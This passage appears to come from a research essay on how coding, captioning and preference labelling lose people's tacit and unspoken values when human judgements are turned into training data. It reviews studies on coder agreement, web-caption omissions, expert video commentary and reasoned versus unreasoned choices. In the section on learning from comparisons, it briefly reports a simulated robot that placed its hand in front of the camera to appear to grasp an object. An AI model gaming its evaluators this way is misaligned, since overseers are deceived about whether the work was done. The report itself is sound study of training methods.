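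The four models were open ones that the researchers ran in compressed form on their own machines, and stronger models were available by the time the study appeared. Telling the models to work up from the 58 specific values, as the experts had, did not clearly help. On whole transcripts, the average F1 was 46.1 with this method and 46.7 with a direct question. On transcripts split into segments, the averages were 41.3 and 47.5.

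### What a majority vote removes

Majority voting favours values that are easy to see. Suppose an interviewee cares about keeping her family safe, which she discusses openly, and about sparing other people embarrassment, which shows only in how she tells a story. Six coders work independently, and each spots the first value with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. Each also has a 0.1 probability of attributing to her a value she doesn't hold. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

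| Rule for keeping a value | Family safety | Sparing embarrassment | Value she doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the average share of coders who mark it | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Keep it if at least four of six mark it | 90% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Keep it if anyone marks it | Over 99.9% | 88% | 47% |

The coders were 2.7 times as likely to spot family safety as sparing embarrassment, but family safety is about 13 times as likely to survive the vote. Hiring more coders makes the disparity worse, because a value that most coders miss becomes less likely to win a majority. With 12 coders and a threshold of seven, the survival rates are 98% and 4%, a ratio of 25. Kostina and colleagues needed three values for every interviewee, so their vote cannot have worked exactly like a fixed threshold, but a value that few experts notice would still rarely reach the top three.

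A frequency-based learner would then be affected by both this distortion and any reporting bias in the interview itself. If the interviewee mentions safety more often than embarrassment, coders have more chances to spot safety, and the vote widens the difference further.

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade et al., 2026) provides some evidence about what real coders miss. Three trained coders and five language models applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. The codes described teaching tasks rather than values. Humans and models agreed most on codes with obvious verbal cues, such as "Grading", and least on about 35 codes that required them to infer a teacher's intention or recognize a teaching pattern.

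An independent education expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them. When the expert had a preference between a human's coding and a model's, it was for the human's 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. On some codes, the human coders had agreed with each other fairly well, but the expert thought they had applied the code too rarely. For a code about English-language skills, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' disputed uses and 30% of the humans'. But for "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils at different levels, the expert endorsed 27% of the models' disputed uses and 86% of the humans'.

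So coders can agree because they all miss the same thing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the study had only one expert judge, and another might have sided with the coders. Still, the study shows that coders can agree closely on labels that an outside expert doesn't approve, so a high alpha is a poor guarantee that a label captures what mattered.

### The case for coding

The best argument for voting is that it filters out values the interviewee doesn't hold. In the table above, such a value gets through 47% of the time if a team keeps every value that any coder marks, but only about one time in 800 if the team requires four votes. When only one coder reports that the interviewee spares people embarrassment, that coder may have noticed something the others missed or may have imagined it, and the coder's confidence doesn't show which.

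Codes also let others check a researcher's claims. If a researcher who interviewed forty carers writes that they value patience, a critic can ask how many expressed it, read the passages, and look for carers who said the opposite. Without codes, two vivid interviews can dominate the researcher's memory of all forty. By coding their interviews, Ronaghi and colleagues found that keeping staff was a problem at all 12 of the health centres they studied, which no single interview could have shown. They then added measures for employee wellbeing to a diabetes programme that had not included any.

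It is also unrealistic to tell everyone to read everything closely. One researcher on that project spent 20 hours coding three transcripts with four codes. At that pace, one person would have needed 93 working weeks to code the material from all 12 centres with the project's 19 codes, but the team had nine months.

Coding is therefore a reasonable way to find out how common something is across many people, provided that coders can detect it, but a bad way to learn how one person weighs two values against each other. To study that weighing, researchers have tried to keep more of what coding normally discards.

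### Keeping the disagreement

A team can forward every coder's judgement instead of taking a vote. In the illustration, this would keep the ratio at 2.7, but it would also keep the invented value at 10%.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on gender-related topics. Most responses received about three ratings, and raters differed on 85% of the responses. For toxicity, alpha within demographic groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, close to the figure for the experts on the Chinese interviews. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in different ways.

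| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of that advantage could come from having more training data, since keeping every rating supplies about three examples per response. Discarding all disputed responses likewise left little to train on. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it supplies only one rating per response, as voting does. This suggests that voting discarded useful information, perhaps the difference between a response that everyone mildly disliked and one that a minority found appalling.

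The experiment uses toxicity as a proxy, and another language model scored most of the results. Less toxic text also does not necessarily represent the raters' values faithfully. The experiment shows that a training process can use disagreement, which is necessary for preserving it.

Other recent work supports that narrower point. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes an entry in a competition on learning from disagreement, for which showing the model how each rater had judged other items was crucial. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models' scores track average human ratings less well when raters disagree, and suggests that one reason is that developers train models mainly on clear-cut cases. In Kim and Mitchell (2026), *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, pairs of AI coders debated the passages they had coded differently. Intense debates that ended without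 agreement were associated with higher accuracy, so forcing a consensus would have been a mistake. Accuracy meant matching the existing labels in four datasets from education, law, sociology and medicine, so a coder who saw something those labels missed would have scored lower.

None of this recovers a value that every coder overlooked. If all six experts missed that the interviewee spares people embarrassment, even a complete record of their votes will contain none for that value.

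### Keeping the excerpts

Another remedy is to store the words that led to each code. Ronaghi and colleagues required the language model to attach a quotation to every statement, and a script checked that the quotation appeared in the transcript. In their trials, this reduced the number of invented statements.

A model can quote an interview accurately and still misinterpret it. When the researchers compared the model's analysis of six interviews with a human's, the two often chose the same quotations, but the model tended to generalise one person's remark to the whole health centre. On the relationship between patients and staff, the human focused on how people dealt with each other, while the model focused on structures and processes. The model also emphasised positive findings until the researchers paired each question with one about problems. The team used the model's summaries mainly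 to find passages, then returned to the transcripts to interpret them.

*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) uses GPT-4 to propose codes and group them into themes. As a related safeguard, researchers check whether each theme reflects a shared meaning or only similar wording. "I never rush him" and "I'm always rushed" could easily be grouped under time pressure, although one carer is describing a principle and the other a grievance. An excerpt lets a reader catch this mistake, but anything missing from the transcript will also be missing from the excerpt.

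### Asking the people concerned

Just as participants can correct field notes, they can comment on coded findings, a practice known as member checking. Three recent studies of software engineers used it. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve interviewees read a 15-page report and discussed it individually with the researchers. Their comments added explanations but did not change any interpretations. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), four of five interviewees met to discuss preliminary findings and confirmed, qualified or contradicted particular claims. In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), six participants considered excerpts from the transcripts before the researchers had settled on their themes.

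Participants can probably correct the coding better before the report is finished. Someone who sees her quotation under a tentative heading can object that she meant something else, but it is easy to agree that a finished report sounds about right. These engineers were also checking accounts of their work, and they might have found a list of their values harder to correct.

Language models can now extract values from ordinary conversation, which would make it easy to produce such lists for millions of people. Anthropic's study *Values in the Wild* (2025) used Claude models to identify the values in real conversations with Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers told the model to extract only the values that users stated explicitly. For Claude's side of the conversation, the model could also infer values from how Claude framed an answer or redirected a request. A carer who wrote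 "I believe in letting people manage for themselves" would count as holding that value, but one who kept asking how to help without taking over would not. The researchers had a good reason to protect privacy, but this rule built articulability bias into the study's design.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) had a language model infer people's values and then asked those people what they thought of its inferences. Twenty participants, all in their twenties, chatted with an AI companion for about a month and filled in a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 Schwartz values. The model answered the same questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using the chat logs. It gave the same answer as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 64% of the time. If both had answered at random, those figures would have been 17% and 44%.

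Participants then compared a chart of their own questionnaire answers with a chart of the model's answers, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought their own answers represented them better. The other five preferred the model's chart, in some cases because they had misread a question or habitually chosen the middle of the scale, so questionnaire answers are an imperfect standard too.

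The model's mistakes often came from misreading evidence. It rated one participant low on wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It rated another as very anxious to avoid being shamed because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist, but she said she didn't much care what other people thought. Indirect evidence sometimes worked well. The model correctly inferred how much one man valued a stable country by combining his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

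Another man had rated national stability five out of six, but the model gave it two because the subject had never come up in his chats. Treating silence as indifference is an error that reporting bias makes likely. When he read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about such things, he began to agree with it. Yun and colleagues observed this in several participants and attribute it to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. If people revise their views to fit a fluent explanation, their approval is weak evidence that the extraction was right. Yun and colleagues propose showing people the chat excerpts behind each inference along with reasons against it, and asking for their own view before they see the model's rating.

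## How video becomes captions and labels

A camera left running in the old man's bedroom would record the carer's wait even if nobody thought it worth mentioning. But to train a model on the film, developers usually attach words or labels to it. They cut it into clips, write instructions for annotators, collect captions or labels, and check them. A model may write the captions for footage that people never get to.

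### From the film to the labels

*Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury et al., 2023) documents these steps for a large collection of films of people cooking, dancing, climbing, repairing bikes and practising other skills. Each of the 740 participants wore camera glasses while four or five cameras on tripods filmed them. The labels concern skill, which is only a stand-in for values, although one could also ask how well the carer did her task.

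The team divided the footage into 5,035 takes, each covering one attempt at a task and lasting 2.6 minutes on average. Some later users cut it into much shorter clips, such as the four-second ones used in *X-AQA* (2026), which concerns models that judge the quality of actions. A four-second clip from the middle of the carer's eight-second pause would show a woman with her hands in her lap, looking out of a window, but not the button slipping beforehand or the man turning towards her afterwards.

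Annotators with no special expertise then described every action in the takes. They were asked to write short sentences, such as "C picks up a wrench," with one verb each where possible and a single timestamp. They wrote 432,000. For the carer, the same rules would produce "C puts her hands in her lap" and "C looks out of the window." A single timestamp doesn't show how long she kept her hands there, and annotators asked to describe actions might not record that she was refraining from helping.

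The annotators also marked which outside camera gave the best view of each action. These marks later helped determine which view the experts saw. In the bedroom, the best view might be a close-up of the man's fingers, in which case an expert would never see the carer's face. As a check, two annotators worked independently on many of the videos, and the team released both versions so users can see where they differ.

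### What a coding scheme makes people see

Instructions also affect what annotators notice. In *Professional Vision*, Goodwin (1994) studied how professions teach people to see, starting at a field school for archaeologists. Students there classified the colour of dirt by holding a wet sample against a Munsell chart, a standard book of colour patches. The patches are glossy, unlike dirt, and many samples fall between two patches, so two students could choose different colours for the same dirt. They then entered a colour on a form, which usually kept no record of their doubts.

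Goodwin's other case was the trial of four Los Angeles police officers for beating Rodney King, a Black motorist they had stopped for a traffic violation in 1991. A bystander had filmed the beating, and the prosecutor told the jury that the tape showed objectively what had happened. The defence used the same tape, but taught the jury a coding scheme from police training, in which officers escalate force when a suspect is aggressive and de-escalate when he cooperates. Using this scheme, one expert divided the beating into "ten distinct uses of force", each with its own assessment period. Another, Sergeant Charles Duke, classed a slight rise of King's buttocks while King lay face down as the beginning of aggression. The prosecutor asked Duke whether it also concerned him that an officer had stepped on the back of King's neck, and Duke said it did not.

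The jury acquitted the officers. At a second, federal trial, the prosecutors offered a different interpretation of the tape. They argued that King's leg had jerked because muscles do that when a metal club hits them, and they pointed to the officers who stood by and casually watched. That jury convicted two of the four. Most of the evidence was the same, but the charges were different, the jurors were different, and King testified, so the new interpretation may not fully explain the new verdict.

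Annotators could also code the carer's eight-second pause in opposite ways. It would count as a lapse under the category "responds promptly when the client has difficulty" and as respect under "lets the client set the pace", and a team using either category could still reach a high alpha.

Goodwin also points out that Duke could testify about how police officers see a suspect because they share a profession and its training. When the prosecutor asked what King had perceived, Duke said that he had never been a suspect himself. Care trainers could likewise supply a scheme for judging carers, but old men who need help with their buttons have no professional body to write one. A recording at least lets others dispute the first interpretation. If the court had kept only a list of ten uses of force, the second team of prosecutors could not have shown jurors the officers standing by.

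### Coaches with a pause button

Tacit skill is hard to codify partly because practitioners may lack the words for it, but people who teach the skill may have them. Grauman and colleagues hired 52 experienced coaches and teachers to comment on the films. The coaches watched each video once in full, then again, pausing whenever they had something to say, typically seven times a minute. Their instructions were to criticize and advise rather than describe. In the dance videos, for example, an ordinary annotator wrote that the dancer stepped forward while shimmying her shoulders, whereas a coach said that her hand was rotated slightly inward and her palm should face the ground.

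This supports the economists' view that people can write down much unarticulated knowledge if someone pays for it. Experts worked more than 6,000 hours to produce the project's 117,812 comments, or about three minutes per comment.

The comments also have gaps. The team chose coaches partly for their communication skills, which it tested with live commentary. This introduces articulability bias, because an excellent climber who couldn't explain climbing would not have been hired. All the coaches lived in the United States, although the participants came from six countries and even resuscitation standards differed between sites. Coaches in the same field often coordinated how they scored performances from 1 to 10, which makes scores more consistent but may hide disagreements about what good performance is.

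The coaches could draw on the picture when words were not enough. One said of a dancer's arms, "This line should be completely straight in front of him," and marked the image in red. A transcript includes the words "this line" but not the red mark showing which line the coach meant. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, but the team also released the audio because the coaches' inflection and non-verbal sounds might be useful.

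In about 10% of takes, the performers themselves explained what they were doing as they did it. The team kept this share small because it expected talking to slow people down and wanted most takes without pauses. Dancers and climbers could narrate just before or after the action instead. The carer couldn't have narrated in front of the man without spoiling what she was doing.

The training method determines how much of a coach's comment reaches a model. *ProfVLM* (2025) describes training on the unedited transcripts and a label for one of four proficiency levels, from novice to late expert, which carries at most two bits. In *Learning Skill-Attributes for Transferable Assessment in Video* (2025), a model first learns to name attributes of skill, then to produce feedback and a proficiency score. The original comments averaged four sentences, but *X-AQA* uses summaries of them and prompts the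 model for a single one-sentence suggestion.

### Why captions omit the obvious

The coaches had instructions about what to comment on. Most people who caption pictures on the web have none, and their captions are a major source of training data. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied what such captions leave out, looking at spatial relations, counts, negation, and what happens before or after the moment in the picture. None of these is a value, but they are easy to check against an image.

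The philosopher Paul Grice argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and no more, which explains the omissions. If someone captions a picture "a cat to the left of a dog", readers will wonder why the position matters. "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats", and readers rarely need the number. Nobody mentions that the picture contains no parrots, or that a ball in mid-air will come down. A writer would include such details to answer a reader's question, but a caption writer usually doesn't know who will read the caption or why.

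Kamath and colleagues searched for relevant keywords in LAION, a collection of about two billion images with text from the web, and checked samples of the results by hand. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions express a spatial relation visible in the image. That search covered four phrases ("on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"), so the total for all spatial language must be higher. The figures for other categories were 0.1% for negation, 0.2% for before and after, and 1.7% for counting. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

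They then tested whether larger models or more data would make up for the omissions. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, had to choose the correct caption for an image. The table shows some of their scores and those of o1, a commercial OpenAI model.

| Model | Spatial relations | Negation | Counting | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP model | 30.6% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
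| Small CLIP model trained with translated captions | 27.4% | 15.5% | 23.3% | 51.5% |
| Much larger CLIP model | 26.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |

The CLIP models did worse than chance on negation because they ignored the word "not". Across 32 CLIP models, more computing power did not improve performance on spatial or temporal relations, and improved it very little on negation. Counting did improve, but at that rate, matching humans would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

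Adding captions translated from other languages raised the negation score by four points and lowered the other three scores. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things. The inference is weak because the counting score fell by 20 points, which suggests that the translated data caused some other problem. Searching the foreign captions for numbers and spatial words would have been a more direct test.

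The result for scale is also well supported only for CLIP. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that generates text, the larger version scored 61.7% on spatial relations and the smaller one 37.6%. All the commercial models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and several already scored above 90% on some of the tests, so these results do not show the limits of current models. They also do not show how the commercial models overcame the omissions, because the developers had not published their training data.

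### Asking for what is missing

A better test of reporting bias is to ask people for the missing information and see whether they supply it. Kamath and colleagues had paid writers caption the same 100 images using one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets (COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo), and the researchers wrote the fourth. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for counts and positions, while the researchers' instructions ask for all four kinds of information. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

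| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Counting | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Before or after | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

With the new instructions, negation rose from 2% to 52% and language about before and after rose from 2% to 44%. Part of the second difference is due to COCO's instructions, which told writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. But the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo captions also contained almost no such language. Asking for one kind of information did little to elicit other kinds.

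Requiring longer captions got writers to say more about things they already tended to mention, but it did not replace asking for specific information. When writers had COCO's instructions but had to write at least 50 words, 20% of the captions contained spatial relations and 50% contained counts, about twice as many as before. None contained negation or any mention of before and after.

As Kamath and colleagues point out, better instructions could not have had this effect if the missing information had been hard to put into words. Changing the instructions is therefore a way to distinguish reporting bias from articulability bias. For the film of the carer, a request to note what she refrained from doing might bring out that she didn't raise her voice, but perhaps no request would bring out how she knew when to help. The study tested counting and negation, so applying its findings to conduct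 is an inference.

Asking annotators for more detail recovers what they leave unsaid only if the person asking already has some idea of what is missing. An annotator told to mention something that didn't happen could truthfully write that the carer wasn't wearing a hat. To get a remark about her voice, the person writing the instructions has to know that shouting would have mattered. Asking about values raises a further problem, which Goodwin's trials illustrate. Anyone can check a count against the picture, but a request to note "signs of respect" gives annotators a theory of respect along with the question.

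It is less certain whether captions of this kind produce better models. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a large new dataset, so they fine-tuned the larger LLaVA-1.5 model on about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share as in the captions their instructions had elicited. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, while a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary data reached 50.7%. The 3.7-point difference amounts to about 19 of the 507 test images.

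Even this may overstate how well the method works. The extra counting examples came from an existing dataset of questions about numbers, which covered every number from two to ten equally, but when people in the captioning study counted things, they mostly counted two.

Machine captioning still needs good instructions. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, with instructions to include counts and positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of that text, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% contained a correct count of something in the image. Many of the other cases were mistakes, and in some of the spatial descriptions GPT-4 confused left and right. A captioning model learns from human text with the same omissions, so it may be poor at describing the things its captions are meant to supply.

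### How much captions and tags keep

Even so, a few words can preserve a surprising amount of what people see and hear. *Words Are All You Need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) tested how well descriptions predict which things people consider similar. Similarity judgments are another stand-in for values. In the video experiment, participants watched pairs of short clips and rated how similar the activities were from 0 to 6, covering all 4,950 pairs of 100 clips. Other participants described the clips in captions or short tags. The researchers converted these descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and compared the distances between them with the ratings.

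| Basis for predicting the ratings of video clips | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| All tags from the final round | 0.74 |
| Best of six video models | 0.65 |
| The dataset's own activity labels | 0.64 |
| Tags from the first round | 0.44 |
| One highly rated tag, chosen at random | 0.35 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a simple linear prediction explains. The tags explained 55% and the best video model 42%. The tags did better because the human taggers extracted more information from the clips than the video models did, not because the tags contained more information than the clips. The models were early ones that had learned to classify activities.

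A single random tag explained only 12%, so the researchers lost most of what the tags preserved when they reduced them to one word. The dataset's labels, which are carefully chosen categories, did much better, but they name activities, and the participants were comparing activities.

The tagging procedure also partly solves the problem of knowing what to ask for. Each participant saw the tags that earlier participants had written, rated them, flagged bad ones and could add any that were missing. They earned a cent whenever another participant accepted one of their new tags. Nobody had to specify in advance what the list lacked, and the correlation rose from 0.44 after the first round to 0.74 after the last. But more people had worked on the later tags, so some or all of the rise may come from the extra labour rather than from seeing other people's tags. Participants also won't add a tag for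 something they all take for granted, such as carers not shouting.

The audio experiment used recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in different emotional tones, so a transcript would be almost useless for judging the speakers' emotions. Text-based predictions were still closer on average to people's similarity ratings than predictions from audio models, because the text came from listeners' descriptions of the emotion they heard. A written account can therefore keep paralinguistic information that a cascade's transcript omits, if someone listens for it.

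For images, audio and video alike, the best predictions came from combining embeddings of the descriptions with those from a model that processed the pictures or recordings directly. The improvement over text alone was modest, but it means the perceptual models captured information missing from the text embeddings. Captions from three image-captioning models did far worse, with an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's ratings of images, although captioning models have improved since 2022.

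The people who described clips in these experiments were told what to focus on, an advantage that captions from the web lack. Marjieh and colleagues asked one group to compare the emotions in audio clips and another to describe those emotions, and they did the same for activities in video. A tag such as "dressing" may be excellent for finding other films of dressing but useless for telling a patient carer from a hurried one. The video clips also mostly tested recognition of activities, and researchers have since compared captions with video models on scenes of people interacting.

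## Training on choices that people make without giving reasons

Field notes, codes and captions all require someone to find the right words. A model can also learn from choices that people make without explaining them. Suppose a nurse watches three films of home visits and points to the one that doesn't belong. Her choice is still codification, because it turns the films into a label, but it can reflect a difference in timing that she couldn't put into words. This avoids articulability bias. Choosing can also avoid reporting bias. People rarely write that a carer didn't shout, but if one of the three films shows a carer shouting, nearly every viewer will pick it out.

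### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers had trouble getting experts to explain their decisions when they built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs handled problems that ordinarily need a specialist, such as diagnosing an infection, and their performance depended critically on the facts and rules of thumb that experts used (Stefik et al., 1982). A knowledge engineer therefore interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules, tested them on some cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. The work was slow, and specialists often couldn't say how they had reached a conclusion. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work, called these difficulties the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

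Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent years observing knowledge engineers in their laboratories, thought their methods were partly to blame. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she described engineers who treated knowledge as something to extract from an expert's head. They relied on interviews and seldom watched experts at work. Interviews show what experts believe they do, which can differ a good deal from what they actually do.

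Another approach was to ask experts only for verdicts on particular cases and let a program find rules that fit those verdicts. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared the two approaches in diagnosing soybean diseases. The rules that a program learned from examples performed better than the rules based on what experts said about diagnosis. Experts can apparently diagnose plants better than they can explain how they do it.

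But the program received each case only as a list of values for features that people had already chosen and named, such as the month, the recent rainfall and the condition of the leaves. It could find a better way to combine those features, but it could not discover a symptom that was missing from the list. The experiment therefore did without the experts' account of their reasoning but still described each case in terms that people had chosen. The public soybean files differ from the data in the 1980 paper, as the note *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992) discusses, so later scores are hard to compare with the original ones.

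### A backflip learned from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, without giving reasons. A reward model, a program that learns to score behaviour, learned from these choices and a log of the robot's positions and movements. It received no description of either clip.

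The reward model converts the difference between two clips' scores into a probability:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Meanwhile, the robot practises whatever earns it a higher score, and the person compares clips of its latest attempts. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to teach the robot a backflip. The team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, and the resulting flip was less graceful.

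People can recognize a graceful backflip more easily than they can define grace, although a backflip is not itself a value. The same work also showed how choosing without giving reasons can go wrong. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The people comparing clips preferred the ones that looked right. If they had been required to give reasons, they might have noticed that the fingers were out of sight.

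### How giving reasons can change a judgement

People's explanations of their choices are incomplete, and asking for them may also change what people choose. A developer who collects explanations along with choices may therefore lose some of the evidence that unexplained choices would have provided.

In the best-known experiment on how giving reasons affects people's judgments, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Seven trained panellists had rated 45 jams, according to JoVE, a publisher of filmed science demonstrations, and the students tasted those ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university, before everyone rated the jams. *Thinking too much*, the paper on the experiment,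 is discussed in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which reports that the ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 for students who had written about their studies and 0.11 for those who had analysed the jams.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people who analyse their reasons focus on the wrong criteria. A student may prefer a jam without knowing why. When she has to explain, she mentions something easy to name, such as the lumps, and then adjusts her rating to match. On this account, articulability bias changes the preference itself as well as the written explanation of it.

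In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated how much each piece of information influenced them. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) point out in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* that rating every piece of information did more damage than giving reasons. If that holds for annotators, scoring a film on twenty attributes before giving an overall verdict could make the verdict worse.

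Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for matters of taste, since a student who enjoys the 44th-ranked jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, acknowledged this problem and measured people's later satisfaction instead. Forty-three women looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous. About half wrote down what they liked and disliked about each poster, and the experimenter threw their pages away. Each woman then picked a poster to take home while nobody was watching. Of the 21 women who had not analysed the posters, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

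On the day they chose, the women who gave reasons rated their posters as highly as the others did, but about three weeks later they were less satisfied with them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a funny cat is easier to praise than a Monet, and that the women's original tastes later returned. The sample was small, and only six women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster answered the follow-up call.

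Other evidence weakens the case for collecting choices without reasons. The MIT Press Reader notes that most of the jam tasters tried all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have struggled to remember the taste. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons immediately after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five people are too few to settle the matter. The same article describes several failures to replicate a related finding, that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction, but those failures do not bear directly on the jam experiment.

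Thorsteinson and Withrow had some of their 153 students spend four minutes listing what they liked and disliked about four apartments, but this made no significant difference to their ratings. The students had learned about the apartments from written facts, so they already had words for everything that mattered, unlike people who have just tasted a jam. Similarly, McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that reasoning explicitly made judgements worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one.

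Explaining may even help people learn what they prefer. In *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, Leisti and Häkkinen (2017) asked people to choose between versions of a photograph with slight but easily named differences in blur, noise, colour or brightness. Over a long series of choices, explaining made preferences more consistent. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* reports that people who explain such choices give more weight to less important attributes, and less to the most important one, than people who choose silently. This is an improvement only if the less important attributes deserve the attention.

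Leisti and Häkkinen also discuss a theory that would reconcile many of these results. It holds that verbalizing disrupts the judgement of people who have plenty of experience but lack the concepts to describe it, doesn't affect experts who have both, and helps people who know the concepts but have little practice. If this is right, a professional dance coach can explain her verdicts without impairing her judgement, while a carer with twenty years' experience but no vocabulary for pauses might judge better if nobody asks her why.

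Explanations are also weak evidence of why someone chose as they did. In experiments on choice blindness, which *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* summarizes, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the pictures, and people gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. But choosing can change people's preferences even when they give no reasons. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people rated a face higher after choosing it, even when they knew that the choice had been random. An annotator's earlier choices may therefore partly influence later ones.

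A team that wants reasons in order to check for mistakes, such as being fooled by the robot that only seemed to grasp, could record all of a person's choices before asking her to explain any of them. Explaining the choices could not then affect them, but the team would still have to treat her reasons as a later interpretation.

### Picking the odd one out of three films

Marjieh and colleagues found that captions and tags can predict quite well which things people consider similar, so choices made without giving reasons are worth collecting only if they teach a model something that captions don't. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested this with 250 three-second clips of two people interacting in everyday situations such as cooking, crying or playing the drums. Participants saw three clips at a time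 and picked the odd one out. The 245 participants made 49,484 choices, about 200 each. As with the tags, the researchers measured similarity, which is a stand-in for values.

Each choice implies that the remaining two clips are more alike. Suppose the clips show a hug, a mother comforting a baby and two drummers, and a participant picks the drummers. The first part of the training rule, called triplet loss, uses the distances between a video model's embeddings of the clips:

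loss = max(0, distance within the similar pair − distance to the odd one + 0.2)

Suppose the model initially places the hug at a distance of 0.5 from the comforting and 0.4 from the drumming. The loss is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3. Training changes the weights to bring the hug closer to the comforting and move it away from the drumming. If the distances become 0.35 and 0.55, the loss is zero and this choice has no further effect. Because of the 0.2 margin, the model can't reach zero loss by placing the hug only negligibly closer to the comforting than to the drumming.

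Triplet loss uses one choice at a time. To shape the overall arrangement of clips, Garcia and Isik added a second loss term, which they applied six times in each pass through the training data. This term rewards the model when its distances between 24 clips correlate with how often participants treated those clips as similar. The method changed fewer than 2% of a model's weights, and one training run took about two and a half hours on a single processor.

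The researchers trained on 200 of the clips and tested on the other 50. They excluded roughly half of the choices because these involved clips from both groups, which left 24,096 choices for training and 368 for testing. A choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), so the training choices carried no more than about 38,000 bits in total, the size of a plain text file two pages long.

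Garcia and Isik tested each model by comparing its distances between clips with participants' judgements, then squared the correlation to get the share of variance explained. The captions were single-sentence descriptions written by 150 people for an earlier project. The researchers fed them to 22 language models that convert sentences into embeddings. The table shows the scores of the best of these, MPNet, and of the video and image models that the researchers trained.

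| Model | Before training | After training on people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| CLIP (still frames) | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 |
| MPNet (captions only) | 0.134 | – |

Before training, MPNet narrowly outperformed every model that worked from images or video. It was the only one of the 22 text models to beat the best untrained video model, X3D-M, which scored 0.124. After training, four of the five models in the table outperformed the captions, with VideoMAE the exception.

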